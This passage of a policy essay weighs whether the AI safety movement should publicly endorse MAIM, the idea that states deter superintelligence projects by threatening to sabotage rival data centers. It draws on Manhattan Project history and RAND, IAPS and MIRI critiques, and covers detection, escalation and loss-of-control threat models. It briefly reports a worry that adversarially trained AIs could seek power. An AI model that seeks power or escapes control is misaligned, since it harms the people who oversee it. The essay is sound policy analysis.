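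The army didn't share the scientists' fixation on Germany. In May 1943, when the committee that supervised the project first discussed a target, its members leaned toward a Japanese fleet in the Pacific. By late 1944 Allied investigators had captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left after learning around then that the Germans had given up. Almost everybody else stayed, and work sped up even though the reason for the project had disappeared.

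Germany surrendered in May 1945. In June a committee of seven scientists in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, wrote to the secretary of war. The Franck Report argued that the American monopoly could last only a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any international agreement to control the weapon. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

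Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide received it because the secretary was unavailable. Officials had already decided to use the bomb against Japan without warning. They asked a panel of four scientists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, whether a demonstration could end the war. The panel answered that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use," and added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, who apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

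The scientists were divided, which weakened them further. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, 46% favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, 26% favored a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 15% favored using the weapon in whatever way would end the war with the fewest American casualties. Officials who wanted scientific support for their plan could find it. The AI safety movement also lacks a common position on sabotage.

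The comparison isn't exact. The scientists built the bomb, while the movement would only recommend a capability that others build. Army secrecy also kept the scientists from appealing to the public, whereas today's advocates can publish what they like until they accept a security clearance. And historians still dispute whether a demonstration would have ended the war. Even so, the people whose fear of Germany had started the project had almost no influence on how the government used the bomb.

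### The scientists who shaped arms control

Some of the same scientists did much better later. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as science adviser and moved a committee of leading scientists into the White House. Eisenhower was interested in banning nuclear tests, but his military advisers and some weapons designers told him the Soviets would cheat. He needed to know whether anybody could detect a secret test.

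In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work on that question. They concluded that a network of about 180 control posts could detect most tests down to a fairly small size. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban. New data soon showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and opponents used this to fight a full ban. The 1963 treaty, which scientists had helped make possible, banned tests in the air, in space and under water but still allowed them underground, partly because of the unsolved detection problem.

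The Geneva scientists succeeded where Franck failed partly because they were answering a question the president had asked, and he hadn't yet made up his mind. His generals could tell him that the Soviets were untrustworthy, but only scientists could tell him how small an explosion a seismograph can detect. Both governments also wanted an answer, so each had scientists who could check the other's work.

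Being inside government wasn't enough to let scientists steer policy. In 1945 Oppenheimer's panel recommended what officials had already decided to do. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to proceed, and five years later the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing that opposition among other reasons. Richard Nixon abolished the White House science advisory committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his missile defense and supersonic airliner programs.

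For the AI safety movement, the closest equivalent of the test-detection problem is telling from outside whether a data center is training a forbidden system. Any agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on this ability, and so would MAIM, since a state can't deter a project it can't detect. Researchers who solved the problem would have something presidents need. Their work would also be useful to a saboteur, so they would still have to consider how governments use it. But an agreement gives the other side a reason to ask for their help, which an endorsement of strikes doesn't.

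The Geneva talks also suggest that supporting force need not ruin a scientist's standing abroad. Two of the three American experts, Lawrence and Robert Bacher, had worked on the atomic bomb, and Lawrence had sat on the panel that saw no alternative to using it. Soviet scientists negotiated with both men anyway, because their government had sent them to negotiate and because people who knew how to build bombs knew how to detect them. An American who backed MAIM in 2025 could likewise become an acceptable partner for Chinese experts if both governments asked for the meeting.

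## The case for accepting the costs

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to most of the objections to threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks wrote the essay with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, in reply to analysts who had criticized MAIM since its publication that spring. It ran in September 2025 in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his center funds, and that had printed one of the sharper critiques a month earlier.

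Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss how the policy they defend affects the AI safety movement's reputation, but their arguments supply most of a case for accepting the damage. If they are right, researchers who stay silent about sabotage protect their reputations but leave intelligence and military officials to write the rules for it.

### Will states do it anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and military hackers little reason to prepare attacks on its data centers, because that is their job even in quiet times. Analysts in Washington already understand what superintelligence could do to the balance of power, and Chinese analysts presumably do too. So governments aren't waiting for safety researchers' approval.

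This argument is convincing about spying and preparation, but less so about attacks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is a working paper from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low, and they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. MAIM is based on the opposite expectation, that the state that is behind will attack the one in front.

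In an analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney also estimates the odds for milder forms of sabotage. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but Delaney takes MAIM seriously.

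This argument is also hard to use in defense of an endorsement, because the surer we are that states will sabotage each other whatever anyone says, the less an endorsement can add. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that advocates can still improve how states do it by getting them to agree on warnings, limits and inspections. That is a good answer, but people can support crisis hotlines, inspections and remote sites for data centers without endorsing sabotage. Only a few of MAIM's measures, such as leaving one's own projects exposed, depend on accepting sabotage.

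The movement also has some influence on whether attacks happen, but this doesn't help its case for silence. The revised version of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring a decisive advantage. The newsletter Import AI pointed out the problem this creates for anyone deciding how much to tell policymakers. People who warn a president that superintelligence could settle who rules the world may make a strike more likely, even if they never mention strikes. They arguably owe the president some advice about what not to do as well.

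### Is describing deterrence warmongering?

Analysts at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defense with aggression. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, which a rival could reasonably treat as an act of war, and that the threat of sabotage only maintains a balance.

They are right that explaining why two states may fight isn't the same as calling for a fight. But the title of their essay recommends deterrence as the best option, so they aren't only explaining. They also write that as officials grasp the danger, "norms should shift" toward accepting efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects. That "should" could be a forecast or a wish, and the same ambiguity bothered readers of the original paper.

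The self-defense justification would be strongest at the very end of an AI race, but a threat has to be believable years earlier to deter anybody. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity." They make an exception for a rival whose AI was evidently improving itself at runaway speed, when leaders might accept the risk of nuclear war as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

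*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points to a better reason for speaking publicly, which is that MAIM works only if the people in charge already believe in it. A government that has never heard of the danger won't expect sabotage and won't hold back. Somebody therefore has to make the argument openly. A private briefing in Washington isn't enough, because Beijing has to hear it too. I think this is the most serious reply to anyone who wants the movement to keep its views on force private.

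### Whom the threat restrains

MAIM is meant to restrain its advocates' own countries as well as their rivals, and Hendrycks and Khoja give this more weight than it gets in some of MAIM's publicity. Their evidence that companies plan to let AI do AI research comes from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who both run American firms. They say an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. They also ask states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

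American audiences have often heard a different emphasis. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which introduced the strategy to general readers in March 2025, describes a hypothetical in which China is ahead and the United States must decide how to respond. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm also put American leadership first.

A threat of sabotage can be mutual even when the advice is addressed only to Washington, since China's hackers don't need an American think tank to tell them what they can do. It matters more whether that advice includes giving something up. Washington would find it easy to build better ways of attacking Chinese data centers and very hard to leave American ones within reach of Chinese hackers, so officials could take the easy advice and ignore the rest.

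*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an American research agenda, aims to deter hostile acts against US AI assets and to make such acts rarer and less severe, but MAIM needs those assets to stay exposed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could reject MAIM altogether by promising massive retaliation for any attack, hardening its data centers and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on its rules, and it keeps open the chance of a decisive American victory.

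A defender of MAIM replied under their essay that states should keep AI projects vulnerable even as technology makes those projects easier to hide. They also suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This argument makes sense if the worry is the balance of power, but not if it is loss of control.

### A hearing in Washington

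Governments regularly think about force, so a movement that refuses to discuss it may look naive to them. MAIM got the attention of security analysts. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, calls it compelling and credits it with starting a necessary debate. But his *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while watching each other closely and keeping pace. Each would also disperse, conceal and protect its data centers so that an attack would gain little.

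Another original critic, Karl Mueller, has moved the same way. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making AI projects and their surroundings resilient, without disrupting American progress. Outside RAND, Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about AI and deterrence. So the strategy has received specialists' attention but has persuaded few of them so far.

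People who analyzed sabotage without backing MAIM were also heard. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to Wildeford, Delaney and MIRI's David Abecassis by name, and Rendall and colleagues cite all three. Being heard seems to require knowing the subject but not endorsing MAIM.

Still, the RAND alternative should worry the movement, because hidden, scattered and fortified data centers would be harder to inspect, making any later agreement to slow down harder to verify. If safety researchers leave the subject to people whose main aim is to avoid war without slowing American AI, they can expect policies like this one.

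### What a spy could see

Whether endorsement is worth its costs also depends on whether sabotage would work. The most basic difficulty is knowing when to act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that spies would mostly count chips and data centers, while the decisive advance might be a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected.

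False alarms and missed threats could both be disastrous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and lose everything that MAIM was supposed to protect. Arnold adds that progress may be too fast and spread across too many laboratories for spies to follow, and that spying to monitor a project looks the same as spying to copy it.

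Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a visible line, which they call an intelligence recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation with no humans involved. They say most projections have the recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis objects that this is the latest point at which a state could react. AI also gets better at research gradually, since a model that writes better code is a better AI researcher. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. A company could go from AI-assisted to fully automated research with no single day on which a rival could say it had crossed the line.

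Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them by taking down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, and doubt about whether an attack has happened is much more dangerous than vagueness about how a state will respond to it.

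They also hope that threats will push states into accepting inspections, which would reduce some of the doubt. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to see a rival's projects before it can make a believable threat against them. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers, which satellites or customs officers have a fair chance of detecting. But that line would also cover many harmless projects, and the Chinese experts who compare AI to the internet would see it as a threat to their whole economy.

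### Stopping a project or slowing it

Mazarr and the other RAND critics doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks might do little. Abecassis notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can restore a saved version after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other, but has never seen the sabotage halt AI development.

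Companies could also build data centers underground or spread training across many sites, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take money and time away from research. A rival that did it anyway and refused inspections would at least reveal its intentions.

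Delay is a poor deterrent, because a government that expects to win permanent security won't give up just because sabotage may set it back a year. But for someone who fears loss of control, a year may be what is needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could allow time for better alignment methods and for society to adapt. They expect deterrence to be temporary, since better algorithms and hardware will eventually make giant data centers unnecessary. They also worry that states in a standoff would train AIs to defeat an enemy, which could encourage those AIs to seek power, though they admit that states might train AIs this way anyway.

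### Escalation

An attack on a data center could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney adds in an IAPS analysis that China apparently can't launch a long-range missile strike on the United States that Americans would know to be non-nuclear. Mazarr repeats a warning he made earlier with two colleagues, that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

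Hendrycks and Khoja say these complaints are about racing to superintelligence and are wrongly blamed on MAIM. Fear, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to strike early even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. Agreed warnings and inspections would make early strikes less likely. They compare MAIM to what they call the ongoing American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. That comparison became less reassuring when, six months after their essay, the United States and Iran were at war and Iran was bombing Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Unlike Iran, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

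The case for MAIM is strongest if the alternative is an all-out race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that both carry a risk of nuclear war and say they can't determine which risk is higher. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, an American threat to sabotage Chinese projects would add a danger without removing an existing one, and could persuade Beijing to start racing.

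Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who oppose the AI race, don't reject deterrence. They think it deserves serious consideration if strong evidence appears that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, is close and there are few other options. Otherwise, they think it's unclear whether states should pursue deterrence, and they regard international cooperation as essential. Their support for deterrence is roughly as strong as the evidence allows.

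### A break-even sum

A small calculation shows what a supporter of endorsement has to believe. All the numbers in it are invented, and only the structure matters.

Suppose that endorsing sabotage raises the chance that a state adopts the policy by 2 percentage points, and that adoption cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 points. The endorsement then lowers the risk by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 point. Suppose also that the lost trust lowers the chance of an international agreement by 1 point, and that the agreement would cut the risk by 10 points. This raises the risk by 0.01 × 0.10, also 0.1 point, so the two effects cancel out. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the endorsement would prevent about eight million expected deaths and cause about as many.

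Given these benefits, an endorsement is worthwhile only if it changes the chance of adoption by more than twice as much as it changes the chance of an agreement. Small changes in the assumptions are enough to change whether it is worthwhile.

| Case | Rise in chance of adoption | Cut in risk if adopted | Fall in chance of agreement | Net cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 points | 5 points | 1 point | 0 |
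| States would adopt it anyway | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | −0.09 |
| Officials listen closely to the movement | 4 | 5 | 1 | +0.10 |
| The policy delivers half as much | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Foreign scientists barely notice | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | +0.08 |

The 5-point benefit depends on the disputed question of whether sabotage works. Suppose the policy cuts the risk by 10 points when it holds and adds 5 when it escalates. It then has to hold two times in three to cut the risk by 5 points on average. If it holds only one time in three, the average cut is zero, and persuading a government to adopt it gains nothing.

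Hendrycks and Khoja would add a term to the calculation, because they expect deterrence to lead to agreements. If adopting the policy made an agreement 20 percentage points more likely, the endorsement would gain a further 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.04 percentage points. That would be enough for the starting case to favor endorsement. But if threats made governments less willing to admit inspectors, the same term would count against it.

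The movement's influence on states matters most here, and nobody has measured it. No government has announced that it accepts MAIM in its mutual form, and RAND's specialists have been moving toward resilience instead, so the estimate of 2 points seems generous. Officials would be easier to persuade of a version that targets only China, but it would probably reduce the risk by less and damage trust more. The estimated fall in the chance of an agreement may also be too high, because presidents have many reasons to sign or not to sign that are unrelated to what safety researchers say. Even if both effects are tiny, it matters which is larger. The movement's best-known international successes, such as the extinction statement and the red lines agreed in Beijing, came through the standing of scientists rather than through defense ministries. That is a weak reason to think the movement has more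 to lose among scientists than it can gain among officials.

### Ways to limit the costs

Besides endorsing sabotage or saying nothing, the movement can analyze it without advocating it, as Delaney does for IAPS. Delaney gives reasons for and against each step of the argument, sets out what readers should want depending on whether they prefer MAIM or an American lead, and lists measures that make sense either way, including research on verification and alignment. Officials can use work like this, and foreign scientists can read it without feeling threatened, especially since Delaney's main example has China attacking American projects. Such work protects the movement less well with the general public, as the headlines about the CNAS report showed.

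An endorser can instead insist that the rule binds their own country. In the credibility model, this raised a foreign scientist's trust. It would also address the suspicion among some AI ethics researchers that the movement serves American companies. To be believed, the endorser would have to press Washington to leave its own projects exposed to sabotage. Delaney says that someone who prefers MAIM should oppose the highest level of security for AI companies, which is meant to keep out even the best-equipped governments. But many people in the movement have spent years asking for better security, partly to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Defense officials would hate leaving American projects exposed, and voters who want America to lead would probably dislike it almost as much.

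Supporting sabotage only under a treaty is closest to MIRI's position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses available. Civil liberties groups could at least read a treaty's rules and argue about them in court. Foreign scientists could help write the rules, and their governments would have agreed to them. The commitment would be simpler if it covered only states that had signed. The call for airstrikes in *Time* was not limited in this way. But with that limit, a treaty without the main rivals would have no force against them, and defense officials would see little use in it. Headlines also tend to leave out the treaty condition.

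The movement could also have separate organizations run scientific exchanges and write about force. In the credibility model, an endorsement lowered a foreign scientist's trust in a silent colleague from 70% to 57%, assuming a 50% chance that the two share a motive. If separate staff, boards and funders cut that chance to 20%, trust would fall only to about 65%. Separation helps with foreign scientists and universities, who have time to learn who belongs to which organization. Ethics researchers who treat the movement as one bloc would probably call the separation a front, and the public wouldn't notice it. The Center for AI Safety currently does the opposite, since it is behind the extinction statement and its director also argues for MAIM.

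Openly refusing to endorse sabotage would please the most audiences. Civil liberties groups, foreign scientists and much of the public would welcome it, and it would remove one of the ethics critics' better arguments. But at the rates used in the earlier example, hearing a speaker decline to back sabotage lowers the defense official's confidence that the speaker takes the danger seriously from 30% to about 19%. A person who refuses would therefore need something else to offer, such as Mazarr's mutual promise not to attack or a way to verify an agreement. They would also need a response to countries that cheat, and the obvious one is to cut off their chips.

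Refusing to endorse sabotage works only for people who oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't credibly refuse after what they have published, and a researcher who refuses while privately thinking that force might be justified would face a worse scandal if that view became public. The treaty condition is the honest choice for them. Hendrycks could do the most for MAIM's credibility by telling American officials, as plainly as he tells everyone else, that their own data centers would be targets.
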